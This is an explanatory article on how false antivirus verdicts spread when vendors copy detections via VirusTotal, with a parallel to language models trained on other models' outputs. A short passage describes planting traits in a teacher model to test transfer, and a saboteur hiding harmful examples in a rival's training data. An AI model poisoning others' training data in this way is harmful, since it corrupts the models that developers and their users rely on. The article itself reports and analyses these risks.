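# How false labels and planted behaviours spread: antivirus scanners that copy verdicts and language models trained on model outputs

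## How scanners and language models come to learn from each other

Antivirus companies can see one another's decisions about files on shared scanning websites, which run many companies' products on an uploaded file and show all the results. The best known is VirusTotal, which belongs to Google. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often train a new model on text that an older model wrote. Reusing verdicts and text in this way saves a great deal of work, but it can also spread mistakes. An antivirus product can repeat a rival's wrong decision about a harmless file, and a language model can repeat another model's wrong answer, without anybody checking it first.

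### How an antivirus engine judges a file

Malware is software that deliberately harms the people whose computers it runs on, for instance by stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. Every antivirus product contains an engine that examines files and decides whether each one is malicious. This decision, called a verdict, often comes with the name of a malware family, a group of closely related malicious programs.

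The most direct way to recognise malware is by its hash. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file's entire contents into a string of 64 characters. Identical files always give the same string, and changing a single byte gives a very different one, so an antivirus company can keep a list of the hashes of known malware and check each new file against it. The list catches only files that somebody has already seen, and malware authors can evade it by changing any part of a file. If a harmless file gets onto the list by mistake, the antivirus engine will flag it as malware every time.

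Signatures are looser. A signature is a pattern, such as a sequence of bytes, that identifies a particular piece of malware. A generic signature covers many variants, including some that nobody has seen yet. Heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what looks suspicious, are looser still. Many engines also run the program in an isolated environment and monitor what it does.

Looser detection methods catch more new malware but also make more mistakes. *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (Harley and Canto, 2011) gives the example of packers, tools that compress or disguise a program. Malware authors use them heavily, so some engines treat certain packers as a warning sign. But legitimate software sometimes uses even packers that were plainly meant for malware. An engine that flags these packers will wrongly flag the legitimate programs, while one that doesn't will look worse than its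 competitors when the file is malware.

A false positive is a harmless file that an antivirus engine flags as malicious. VirusTotal (2015) listed the harms: users cannot open software they need, its developer loses business and has to answer many complaints, and the antivirus vendor's reputation suffers. The worst cases involve a key operating system file. Abrams (2017), in *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths*, adds that in a workplace a false positive can do much more damage than a missed piece of malware.

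### One file's path through VirusTotal

The Spanish security company Hispasec launched VirusTotal in June 2004, and Google bought it in 2012. It started with 11 antivirus engines and handled about 5,000 files in its first month, according to Harley and Canto; by July 2011 it had 43 engines. VirusTotal's *How it works* now puts the number at over 70, including services that list dangerous web addresses. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) covers all the reports from a month in late 2021, an average of nearly 1.7 million a day. About a million files a day were new to the service, and roughly half of the reports showed no detections.

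Suppose a small company releases an installer for its bookkeeping program, and a cautious customer uploads it to VirusTotal through the website, a browser extension or a script. VirusTotal computes the file's hash, runs the antivirus engines on the file and publishes their verdicts in a report. Anyone else who has the same installer can then find the report by the file's hash, without uploading anything.

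A VirusTotal report begins with a count of the engines that consider the file harmful, which is 44 of 60 in the sample in VirusTotal's user guide, *Reports*. It then lists each engine's result. An engine may detect the file, call it merely suspicious, find nothing, fail to handle that type of file, or run out of time. A detection carries a label. *MalDICT* (Joyce, Raff and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical one, Trojan:Win32.Androm.abc, which identifies the kind of malware, the system it runs on and the family (here Andromeda), followed by a suffix. Other vendors call the same family Gamarue or Wauchos, so two engines that agree can appear to disagree. For some types of file, the report now also includes a verdict from an AI system. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced one such system, which rates extensions for a popular code editor as benign, suspicious or malicious.

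Suppose one of the 60 engines wrongly flags the bookkeeping installer because of a heuristic about packers. Under VirusTotal's *Historic Privacy Policy* (2022), which took effect in January 2023, every partner receives the files that its own engine did not flag but at least one other partner's engine did. This sharing matters most for the spread of errors, because a single wrong verdict is enough to send the installer to all the other vendors as a file they may have missed.

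VirusTotal (2012) openly described this forwarding, in a statement that dates from 2007, as one of the service's two purposes, alongside checking suspicious files with several programs. Under the access scheme that VirusTotal (2025) announced, vendors that contribute an engine get a free "feed of blindspots". The announcement doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably means much the same thing. Some customers pay for more. Van Liebergen and colleagues used a commercial feed that includes the report on every submission and lets subscribers download any file from the past seven days.

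VirusTotal has warned for years against reading too much into its reports. A green tick beside an engine's name means only that the engine did not detect the file. In *What does the green circle with a white tick mark icon mean?*, VirusTotal explains that it avoids the word "clean" because antivirus products flag malicious files and do not certify that other files are safe. The engines on the site also do not always behave like the vendors' commercial products. According to *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?*, they are command-line versions, which may lack the behaviour monitoring of the desktop product. Some come from products that guard a company's network, where vendors can use more aggressive heuristics because false positives are less visible. VirusTotal says that vendors also very often give their engines special settings for the site, such as stronger heuristics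 or signatures still in testing. The engine that flagged the installer on VirusTotal may therefore not flag it for any of the vendor's paying customers.

Scanners can disagree about a file without any verdict being false, so even a correct reading of a report may not settle whether the file should be detected. Abrams submitted rabbit.exe, an old prank program that shows a message box and makes the computer loudly announce that its user is watching pornography. Nine engines gave it the family name Zusy, which most descriptions associate with password stealers and similar programs. Twelve used the word "joke" in their labels, and twenty detected nothing. Abrams thinks that detecting it and ignoring it are both defensible, since the program does no damage but could get somebody fired.

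### Why two engines agree

If a second engine flags the bookkeeping installer a week later, its vendor may have copied the first. There are several more innocent explanations.

The two products may contain the same engine. Many antivirus companies license their technology from others. Joyce and colleagues found 11 products in their data that used the engine of the Romanian company Bitdefender to varying degrees, often alongside their own detection methods. ZoneAlarm formerly used the engine of the Russian company Kaspersky. A mistake in a licensed engine can appear under several brand names at once without any company looking at another's verdict. Or the two products may have the same owner. VirusTotal's *Contributors* lists some companies that run two or three engines on the site, including Bitdefender.

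Separate companies with separate engines also exchange files. Once VirusTotal has forwarded a file, a dozen laboratories may examine it in the same week and independently reach the same conclusion. Harley and Canto describe laboratories that use other vendors' scanners as a filter, assuming that a file detected by more than one of them deserves a closer look, possibly by a human analyst. A rival's verdict then affects which file the analyst opens first, but the analyst still decides whether it is malicious. Laboratories can also agree without any contact because the file is malicious and easy to recognise as such.

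For these reasons, a rising number of detections is weak evidence of copying. Abrams followed one malicious file that 3 of 39 scanners detected on 5 June 2017 on a scanning service other than VirusTotal. Four days later, 34 of 61 products on VirusTotal detected it. We would hope to see about this increase when vendors share samples and do their jobs, but widespread copying could produce the same numbers.

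A copied detection is a verdict that a vendor adopts because another vendor gave it, without independently analysing the file. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) told vendors not to copy detections. It also required every scanning company that wanted to receive the others' results to add its own engine to the public site. Some firms had apparently been using these results without contributing their own. In Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*, Genes of the antivirus company Trend Micro claimed that certain smaller companies kept no detection data of their own and simply used VirusTotal's, though he was talking about competitors, which is a reason for caution. The industry already knew about the problem. By 2011, experiments had shown vendors copying detections, and Harley and Canto were calling the result "cascaded false positives".

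Joyce and colleagues count copying, licensing and common ownership among the leading causes of agreement between products. They add that there seem to be other causes, which nobody understands well. The report on the installer shows that two engines flagged it, but not which of these causes explains the agreement. That information stays within the two companies.

### How one language model trains another

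A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers. Training means showing the model a text and nudging the parameters so that the tokens that actually follow become more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the quantity

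L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave each token a high probability in view of the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A false sentence in the training data pulls on the parameters exactly as a true one does.

Developers usually begin with pretraining, which trains the model on an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and turns it into something like an assistant.

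People who can write those examples well are slow and expensive, while a capable model can produce thousands in the time a person needs for one. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The model that produces the training data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Developers now use distillation on an industrial scale, to give a small, cheap model much of a large model's ability or to catch up with a competitor.

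Suppose a developer's script asks the teacher model what year VirusTotal opened, and the teacher wrongly answers 2006. The script saves the question and answer as one line in a file of about a hundred thousand. Fine-tuning on that file adjusts the student model's parameters so that "2006" becomes a more probable answer to the question. The file does not record that the teacher was guessing, or that it might have said 2004 if the script had asked again.

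Some of that doubt survives in another form of distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. For each position the training then lowers

− Σᵥ p_teacher(v) log p_student(v),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. If the teacher gave 2006 a probability of 50 percent and 2004 a probability of 40 percent, the student moves towards both figures. This needs access to the teacher's internal numbers, which a company has for its own models and mostly lacks for a rival's. Whoever distils a rival's model generally has to work from text.

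Synthetic data is the wider term for any training data that a model wrote. It includes the question-and-answer file above, as well as textbooks, exercises and computer programs that developers generate with a model for pretraining. Developers also include some synthetic data unintentionally, because people publish chatbot text on the web and developers collect web text for the next round of pretraining. The new model then learns from the older models that wrote that text.

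### Where false labels start

Some errors are unintentional, as when a scanner's heuristic flags a harmless installer or a teacher model gets a date wrong.

Someone can also plant a false label deliberately to test whether others copy it. An antivirus company can make its own engine flag some harmless files, see which other engines then flag them too, and publish the result. Similarly, researchers train a teacher language model to have an odd preference, have it write data for a student model, and check whether the student has the preference too. These tests put false labels into circulation, but the people who run them disclose what they did, so others can remove the labels.

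A saboteur can use the same technique, without announcing it, to make a competitor's product fail. The saboteur does not even need an antivirus engine. It may be enough to alter a legitimate file so that it looks malicious and upload it to VirusTotal, which forwards it to antivirus vendors. With language models, the saboteur would hide harmful examples in data that a rival is likely to train on. A vendor or developer who copies without checking cannot tell whether a label began as a mistake, a test or an attack, because it looks the same in each case.

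## How one scanner's false detection reaches the others

In 2014 an investigator was searching a copy of a hard drive when ClamAV, a free antivirus program, flagged one of the files as malware. The investigator did not much trust ClamAV and uploaded the file to VirusTotal, where 14 of about 50 other products also flagged it. But the file belonged to a legitimate program for managing desktop computers. It matched the generic signatures that vendors keep for malicious downloaders because it could download other files. According to *CSAM* (Ullrich, 2014), more of the large vendors began to detect the file after the upload, and soon the investigator's own antivirus product was quarantining the program.

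Nobody outside those vendors knows how they reached their verdicts, but a detection can be copied in a few simple steps. One engine wrongly flags a file, and once somebody uploads the file to VirusTotal, the service passes the file and the verdict on to other vendors. Laboratories receive hundreds of thousands of files a day, according to Harley and Canto, so software has to handle most of them. That software may run the file and study its behaviour. It may also check the other engines' verdicts and, if enough engines or a well-regarded one flagged the file, add the file's hash to the vendor's list of known malware. The next update delivers the new detection to the vendor's customers. The detection also appears on VirusTotal, where the next vendor's software can count it along with the others.

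Vendors that still consider the file harmless then come under pressure to detect it too. In a comment on a 2010 blog post by the antivirus company Panda Security, a former employee of its competitor ESET recalled that Kaspersky had once mistaken UPACK, a harmless packer, for a worm called Skynet. Within a day or two every vendor detected UPACK, he wrote, and people flooded ESET with copies of it and shouted at the company for missing it. He was writing from memory and may have exaggerated in saying "every vendor". But his account of the complaints is believable, because a user who sees twenty detections in a report will usually assume that the other engines have missed something.

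### How product tests reward agreement

Vendors also have a commercial reason to agree with each other, which Kalkuhl (2010), a senior virus analyst at Kaspersky, described in *On the way to better testing*. Computer magazines publish comparisons of antivirus products, and a good result sells software. In the cheapest kind of comparison, a static test, each product scans a large folder of samples without running them, and the tester counts the detections. The folder may contain hundreds of thousands of files. Testers can check only some of these, so they classify the rest by source and by other scanners' verdicts. If several scanners wrongly flag a harmless file, it then goes into the test as malware, and a vendor whose product correctly ignores it loses a point.

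Suppose the folder contains 100,000 files, 500 of which are harmless files of this kind. An engine that detects all the real malware and none of the harmless files will score 99.5 percent. A competitor that also copies the false detections will score 100 percent. That half a point matters when vendors are used to scores above 99 percent, and Kalkuhl suggested that vendors might have to give up such scores if tests became more realistic.

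Kalkuhl blamed the magazines, since they order the tests. He thought most would choose a cheap static test with an impressive million samples, some months old, over an expensive dynamic test, in which each product has to stop a smaller number of new, properly checked threats. This explanation is convenient for the vendors, who decide for themselves whether to copy detections. But people outside Kaspersky had also noticed testers relying on scanners' verdicts. ESET mentioned a much smaller test that counted a file as malware if four or more scanners detected it.

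Copying can hurt a vendor's test results, because good testers also check how many harmless files each product flags. Some vendors dispute these results by arguing that a file must be malware because other products detect it on a shared scanning service, even after the tester has told them it is clean. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives (2026) rejects this argument and calls it "copycat behaviour we increasingly observe". The same words were already in its *False Alarm Test March 2025* (2025), so they are poor evidence of a recent increase.

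### Panda's harmless test file

In March 2010 Panda Security published a small program called PandaCloudTestFile.exe, which let customers check that their antivirus product could reach Panda's servers. The program only made the product query those servers, which Panda had manually set to report the file as malicious, so a warning meant that the connection worked. Competitors' engines began to flag the file too, although Panda had not intended it as a test of them, and Panda published the dates and labels. The table shows when each engine first flagged the file.

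| Date in 2010 | Engines that newly flagged the file | Name they gave it | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Panda | Trj/CI.A | 1 |
| 11 March | Symantec | Suspicious.Insight | 2 |
| 20 March | Kaspersky | Bredolab.djl | 3 |
| 24 March | McAfee+Artemis | Artemis, with a string of digits and letters | 4 |
| 26 March | Fortinet, TheHacker | Bredolab.DJL, Bredolab.dmb | 6 |
| 31 March | Antiy-AVL, Jiangmin, VBA32 | Bredolab, with three different endings | 9 |
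| 3 April | TrendMicro | Monder | 10 |
| 5 April | a-squared, Ikarus | Bredolab | 12 |
| 12 April | CAT-QuickHeal | Bredolab.djl | 13 |
| 17 April | VirusBuster | Bredolab.BLU | 14 |
| 21 April | Sunbelt | a generic name | 15 |
| 30 April | AhnLab-V3, AVG | Bredolab, a generic name | 17 |
| 5 May | McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, ViRobot, TrendMicro-HouseCall | Bredolab (the first three), Monder | 21 |
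| 13 May | Norman | a "suspicious" label | 22 |
| 14 May | PCTools | Bredolab | 23 |
| 15 May | Authentium, F-Prot | Backdoor2.GXIM | 25 |

Symantec's label on 11 March was a reputation warning, which meant little more than that few people had the file. Nine days later, Kaspersky gave the file a much more specific label, Bredolab, which is a real family of malware that gives attackers a way into the victim's computer. Panda's file had nothing to do with Bredolab. Another 22 engines flagged the file over the next eight weeks, and 14 of them called it Bredolab.

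The wrong name is much better evidence of copying than the wrong verdict. Several engines might independently distrust a small, rare program, but there are so many malware families that 14 engines are very unlikely to have chosen the same unrelated one by chance. Fortinet and CAT-QuickHeal even used Kaspersky's ending, djl, which marks a variant within the family. TheHacker and VBA32 shared a different ending, dmb, so one may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third vendor.

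However, the 22 engines represent only about 17 separate decisions if each group of related engines is counted once. Three of the entries are McAfee's and two are Trend Micro's. Ikarus and a-squared flagged the file on the same day, and a-squared's label ended in "IK", which suggests that it used a licensed Ikarus engine. Authentium and F-Prot gave identical labels, also on the same day. Of the roughly 17 decisions, 12 involved the name Bredolab.

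Even the name does not prove that a vendor skipped its own analysis, because a laboratory could have examined the file, wrongly concluded that it was malicious and then looked up what others called it. In 2014 an anonymous member of the Wilders Security forum described the same pattern with other files. The member reported making harmless files that only Kaspersky flagged at first. According to the post, later scans soon showed Qihoo, Tencent and Antiy flagging them too, with Tencent and Antiy using Kaspersky's detection name. The post includes no scan reports, so it is weak evidence, but Antiy is also among the engines on Panda's list that reported Bredolab.

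Panda Security pointed out the irony that Kaspersky had been complaining about copycats only weeks before its own mistake. Panda argued that vendors that object to others copying their signatures should also take care not to issue false detections that others may copy. The source of Kaspersky's verdict is unclear, but its laboratory may well have received the file because Panda's engine had flagged it.

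Kaspersky had withdrawn the detection by 3 June. About two weeks later, a reader of Panda's blog scanned the file again and found that 18 vendors still flagged it. Panda's list had included 24 engines besides Kaspersky's, so some vendors may have corrected the error, but most apparently had not. VirusTotal's forwarding spreads detections much better than it spreads corrections, since a vendor that has copied a detection has to rescan the file to find out that the original was withdrawn.

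The practical damage was probably small. The file was harmless and few people needed it. Panda Security also noted that consumer products have additional checks, such as lists of known good programs, that can stop a bad signature from having any effect.

### Planting a false detection on purpose

Kaspersky had already taken part in two deliberate tests by then. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. According to Kalkuhl, more than 20 scanners flagged the file some months later. The magazine presented the result at a security conference that October, and representatives of several vendors agreed that something had to change. More than 20 scanners was a large share, since VirusTotal still had only 43 engines in 2011. But the test had no second file for comparison, and over several months a file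 can reach a laboratory by many routes.

Kaspersky repeated the test on a larger scale in time for a press event in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them, and re-uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten of the falsely detected files, with "up to 14" companies involved. Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics had probably caused some of these detections, but considered the influence of shared scanning obvious. It gave the files to the journalists to check for themselves.

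The ten files without a false detection should have been the most informative part of the experiment, because they show what happens to similar files that Kaspersky does not flag, but Kaspersky's account gives no result for them. If other engines also flagged many of these files, heuristics that reacted to the way Kaspersky built them would be a good explanation for the whole result. If all ten stayed clean, Kaspersky's verdicts made the difference, either because other vendors copied them or because VirusTotal forwarded only the flagged files to those vendors, which then made their own mistakes. The second explanation requires many laboratories to misjudge harmless files within ten days, so copying seems likelier, but the missing result would have helped to settle the question.

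ESET, which was not among the companies that had followed Kaspersky, called the experiment "a little suspect". Several vendors had detected only one or two of the files, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of flagging whatever Kaspersky flags. At least one company had labelled all of them as suspicious rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner, which ESET thought defensible as a short-term measure. A vendor might also add a detection because of another vendor's reputation and remove it after an analyst has looked at the file, so a VirusTotal report could include the detection before it is removed. These objections cast more doubt on the figure of 14 companies than on the basic finding, since some vendors could still have copied some of the detections, and even a temporary false positive can block a program that somebody needs.

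In its most interesting objection, ESET wondered whether vendors had responded to the false detections by writing a heuristic that flagged any program built the way Kaspersky's files were. The journalist Larry Seltzer had reported that at least two products later flagged a "hello world" program, a beginner's exercise that only displays those words, which was built with the same compiler and settings. If ESET's suspicion was right, the planted labels would have spread between vendors and also caused some engines to flag harmless programs that Kaspersky had never touched. ESET thought Kaspersky would then share the blame. But Seltzer's observation is also consistent with the heuristic having existed before the experiment, which would explain some of the original detections without any copying.

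The two companies also disagreed about the remedy. Kalkuhl wanted magazines to replace static tests with dynamic ones. ESET answered that the problem was a lack of validation, because nobody had checked whether the samples were malicious, and that a good static test was better than a bad dynamic one. ESET seems right, since vendors would still lose marks for correct verdicts in a dynamic test full of mislabelled files.

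Soon afterwards Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley published a joint statement, Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*. They agreed that false positives can spread from one vendor to another and seriously bias comparative tests. They did not blame VirusTotal or scanning with many engines as such, and they recommended dynamic tests with small, properly validated sets of samples. The statement thus accepted each side's main point. They also decided to stop arguing about the details of the demonstration, which left open the questions about the ten other files and how much each vendor had copied.

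Later accounts have confused the two tests. In August 2015 Reuters, reporting an allegation by former employees that Kaspersky had sabotaged its competitors, wrote that the company had created ten harmless files for its 2010 experiment. Kaspersky had created 20 and falsely flagged ten of them. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) then attributed the ten files to the German magazine, which had made only one file, in 2009. In 2016 the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, wrote in *Darwinism in IT Security, Pt. 3* that "we conducted" the 2009 test, although the magazine had run it with his company's help. Confusing the tests makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the larger number of files in Kaspersky's own test appears to come from an independent magazine.

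Kaspersky called the 2010 test a "one-time experiment" in a statement that the technology site Lowyat.NET added to *Kaspersky Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Trip Up Competitors*. The company said the files were so useless that flagging them could not hurt anyone. That defence is fair for the 20 files, but it does not cover the "hello world" program if ESET's suspicion was correct.

Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, ran its own test in 2012 or earlier. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had slightly modified two clean files and sent them to testing laboratories, saying the files were harmless and asking how the laboratories' systems classified them. Seven antivirus products flagged the files immediately. A week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web had planted no false detection and its own engine had never flagged them.

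The first seven detections may have been ordinary mistakes, since an altered copy of a legitimate program can look like an infected one. The increase during the following week is more suspicious, but Sharov described the test from memory several years later, and he did not name the products or say how many there were. Judging by Dr.Web's test, a few honest errors seem to be enough to start a cascade, even if no vendor starts one deliberately.

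### Uploading some files and keeping others back

Another way to look for copying is to upload only some of a set of similar files and see whether a product treats them differently from the rest. Neil Rubenking, who reviewed antivirus software for PCMag, did this in 2014 with Tiranium, a little-known product. An anonymous researcher had told him that it looked files up on VirusTotal. His article, which survives as cyberinfocts' *Do You Trust Your Antivirus?* (2014), describes how he altered his malware collection so that every file had a new hash and checked that VirusTotal had none of them. Tiranium scanned the files for hours without finishing. He then uploaded some of them to VirusTotal, where most engines detected them, and immediately scanned those files again. Tiranium recognised them at once, while the scan of the remaining files got stuck as before.

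The Tiranium server that should have analysed the files later turned out to be down, so the files Rubenking had kept back never got a proper verdict. But the outage also makes it hard to see how Tiranium could have analysed the uploaded files so quickly. The company confirmed that it used VirusTotal and claimed to receive samples from it like all the others, but it was not on VirusTotal's list of contributors. Rubenking found no direct connection from his computer to VirusTotal and stopped short of accusing Tiranium of stealing others' work.

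Eddy Willems, a Belgian security expert, made a cleaner comparison in 2025. He tested Ultra AV, a product to which many of Kaspersky's American customers had been moved, and which he had never heard of in more than three decades in the industry. He described the test in an interview with Acohido in *SHARED INTEL Q&A*. He took real malware that Ultra AV detected and changed one byte in each file, which altered the hash but not the behaviour. These copies were set A. He then made set B by changing a different byte in each original. Ultra AV detected none of the files in either set, which suggests that it recognised the originals by something close to their exact contents.

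Willems then used a separate computer to upload five files from set A to VirusTotal, and kept scanning both sets with Ultra AV every day. Ultra AV flagged three of the five uploaded files on the fourth day and the other two on the fifth. It flagged none of the files he had not uploaded.

Coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Set B was a duplicate of set A, so Willems must have kept back at least five files. If uploading made no difference and Ultra AV happened to flag five files out of ten, the chance of its flagging exactly the five uploaded ones would be

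1 / C(10, 5) = 1/252,

or about 0.4 percent, and lower still if he kept back more. Willems once worked for Kaspersky, the product that Ultra AV replaced, and until November 2024 for another competitor, G DATA, according to Willems's own website. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, which would be easy to do.

But the result could come from copying or from analysis prompted by the upload, because the upload gave laboratories the files themselves as well as other engines' verdicts on them. Ultra AV's supplier may have waited until enough engines detected each file and then copied their verdicts. Or it may have obtained the files, analysed them over four or five days and correctly concluded that they were malware. Ultra AV did not flag the nearly identical files that Willems had kept back, so whatever it added was narrow, perhaps just the five hashes. Copying would produce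 such narrow detection, but so would analysing a file and then blocking it in the easiest way. Willems says that the company did not deny his findings and called them "a positive for consumers", but this reply does not show which explanation is right.

A test that combined this design with Kaspersky's would come closer to an answer, but none of the published tests did this. The researcher would upload harmless files, get a cooperating vendor to flag half of them, and make sure every laboratory received all the files. Competent analysis should find all the files harmless, so a product that flagged only the half with the false detection would be relying on the other vendor's verdict.

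### Theft or division of labour

Eugene Kaspersky regards copying detections as close to theft. He described one group of companies that pays for experts and infrastructure, and another group of "parasites" that takes the resulting verdicts through VirusTotal's paid service, sometimes with the names still attached, and sells them as artificial intelligence. He reproduced marketing documents in which two companies described VirusTotal as part of their detection process, but he admitted that the practice was legal. However, Kalkuhl had written in 2010 that his company's own scanner detected some files because of other scanners' influence.

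Others see nothing wrong with relying on another vendor's work. In the comments on the KrebsOnSecurity article, a reader, Kurt Wismer, argued that files a trusted competitor has already classified are less likely to be harmless than files from any other source. He wrote that vendors that really collaborate should divide the samples between them, and that having everybody repeat the same analysis defeats the purpose. Another reader argued that no company could analyse all the new samples, well over 100,000 a day, so a vendor that refused to use others' results would let more malware through to its customers. He made an exception for companies that do no analysis of their own, which he thought deserved to go out of business.

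This is a good argument for sharing, and speed matters when new malware is spreading. But vendors can use each other's verdicts without simply adopting them. Kalkuhl thought it useful to know that ten vendors called a file a Trojan downloader, because it told an analyst where to start. VirusTotal's 2016 rule against copying made a similar distinction, since it concerned signatures copied without any scrutiny.

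Wismer's division of labour also works only if somebody does the work properly and the others find out when it is wrong. Neither condition was met for Panda's file. At least a dozen vendors used a family name that no correct analysis could have produced, and many kept their detections after Kaspersky dropped its own. Someone reading the VirusTotal report in May 2010 would have seen 20 or more engines apparently confirming one another.

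The same thing can happen when vendors exchange samples privately. According to its blog post, Panda once received a batch of files that were all supposed to be Conficker, a widespread worm, but one was not. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's director of antimalware research, told Reuters in 2015 that the whole industry had been vulnerable because its systems "were based on trust".

Sharov's conclusion was the opposite of Wismer's. He said that a vendor which analyses every file itself will never fall for a test like Dr.Web's. That claim is too strong, because Dr.Web has false positives too, as Sharov acknowledged. No company can collect every clean file in the world to test its signatures against. Independent analysis does not prevent mistakes, but it makes it less likely that many vendors will make the same one.

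Paying for another company's verdicts would address Eugene Kaspersky's complaint about theft, but it would not make the verdicts more accurate. If a-squared was using a licensed Ikarus engine, it was entitled to Ikarus's detections, but it still wrongly identified Panda's test file as Bredolab.

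## What scan records show about copying, and why counting votes misleads

Each test with planted files covers only a handful of them. VirusTotal's records cover many millions of files and include the date of every scan, so researchers can also look for copying in the timing of ordinary verdicts. If one engine regularly changes its verdict a few days after another does, its vendor may be copying the other engine's verdicts.

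Aziz Mohaisen and Omar Alrawi published one of the earliest systematic comparisons of antivirus engines in 2014. They found that many engines' detections followed those of a leading product, and suspected that vendors were copying or sharing information, according to *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022). But if one vendor is better at finding new malware, others will detect it later, so we would expect a leader and followers even without copying.

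### Following verdicts from day to day

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) followed the verdicts much more closely in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They chose 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every file daily for 13 months and analysed the verdicts of 65 engines. They needed new files because an old file's record might begin after most of the copying had happened.

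An engine's verdicts on one file form a string of digits, one for each day, with 0 for "not flagged" and 1 for "flagged". The string 0001111 means the engine began to flag the file on the fourth day. The 65 engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times, and more than two thirds of these changes were brief glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and reversed it the next day. Most changes coincided with an update to the engine, but in 15 percent of cases the same engine version with the same update date gave a different verdict, which the researchers could not explain.

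To find engines that behaved alike, Zhu and colleagues cut each string into weeks and described each week with four numbers: how often the verdict changed to malicious, how often it changed back, and the lengths of the longest runs of 0s and of 1s. They compared these numbers for each pair of engines on each file, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match, and averaged the scores over all the files. Two engines can score high without ever agreeing that a file is malicious. If one flags a file only on the second day of a fortnight and the other only on the tenth, they score 0.87 because neither flags it on most days. Only scores very close to 1 are informative, so the researchers grouped engines at a distance of 0.01 from a perfect match, which produced five groups containing 16 engines.

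| Engines in the group | Likely connection |
|---|---|
| BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, GData, MicroWorld-eScan, ESET-NOD32 | Probably Bitdefender's licensed engine, except for ESET |
| McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, Microsoft, Cyren | The two McAfee engines have the same owner; the others are separate companies |
| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine |
| Avast, AVG | The companies merged in 2016 |
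| K7AntiVirus, K7GW | Same owner |

In the group of six, a typical pair of engines had almost identical strings for 98 percent of the files. Licensing and ownership explain most of the table, but they don't explain why ESET resembled Bitdefender or why Microsoft resembled McAfee. In the researchers' smaller study of 2,071 Android apps, the Bitdefender group appeared again, but without ESET.

Similarity does not show who follows whom, so Zhu and colleagues also calculated an influence score for each pair of engines:

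p(i,j) = |A(i→j)| / |A(i)|

Here |A(i)| is the number of times engine i changed its verdict in a given direction, and |A(i→j)| is the number of times engine j made the same change to the same file within the next seven days. Suppose engine i starts flagging 200 files during the year, and engine j starts flagging 60 of them within the following week. Then p(i,j) is 60/200, or 0.3. If engine i follows only 5 of engine j's 100 new detections, p(j,i) is 0.05, and j appears to follow i much more than i follows j.

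Four engines, AegisLab, Arcabit, Comodo and F-Secure, appeared to follow almost all the others. No engine strongly influenced all the others, although Ikarus had the largest total influence on new detections. Engines also responded much more to a recent change than to a verdict that had stood for a week. This was especially clear when they dropped detections. They tended to do so soon after another engine had dropped the same detection, and an engine that had never flagged the file had little effect. A vendor that publicly corrects its own false positive may therefore influence other vendors more than one that never flagged the file.

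But the influence score does not correct for coincidence. AegisLab changed its verdicts more often than any other engine, about 359,000 times, and F-Secure came second. AegisLab's total works out to about 25 changes per file, half of them towards "malicious", or one new detection of the average file every 32 days. An engine that changed its verdicts this often, independently of the others, would still start to flag a file within seven days of another engine in roughly a fifth of cases. Some apparent followers may therefore just be unstable. Coincidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because random changes should match most other engines about equally well, whereas AegisLab followed Microsoft in particular, and Comodo followed Cylance and Qihoo-360.

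### Other reasons for following

Even if one scanner really does tend to follow others, it may not be copying them. Products that share an engine or an owner may receive the same update a few days apart. If a laboratory receives a newly flagged file from VirusTotal, analyses it properly and adds a detection within the week, it will raise the influence score just as a copier would. So will a laboratory that finds fast-spreading malware without any help.

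Zhu and colleagues warn that their results do not necessarily show direct copying. Several engines may instead be responding to the same outside source, such as a blacklist, some more slowly than others. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas cite the study as having determined that copying is widespread in the antivirus industry, which is a stronger claim than the study makes.

The results for Android apps also count against the idea that some vendors have a general policy of copying. F-Secure, Comodo, AegisLab and Arcabit, the four main followers on Windows programs, were leaders on Android. The Android study lasted only 46 days, but a vendor with such a policy should be a follower on both platforms. It seems more likely that vendors are strong in different areas and slower in the rest, where they may or may not copy.

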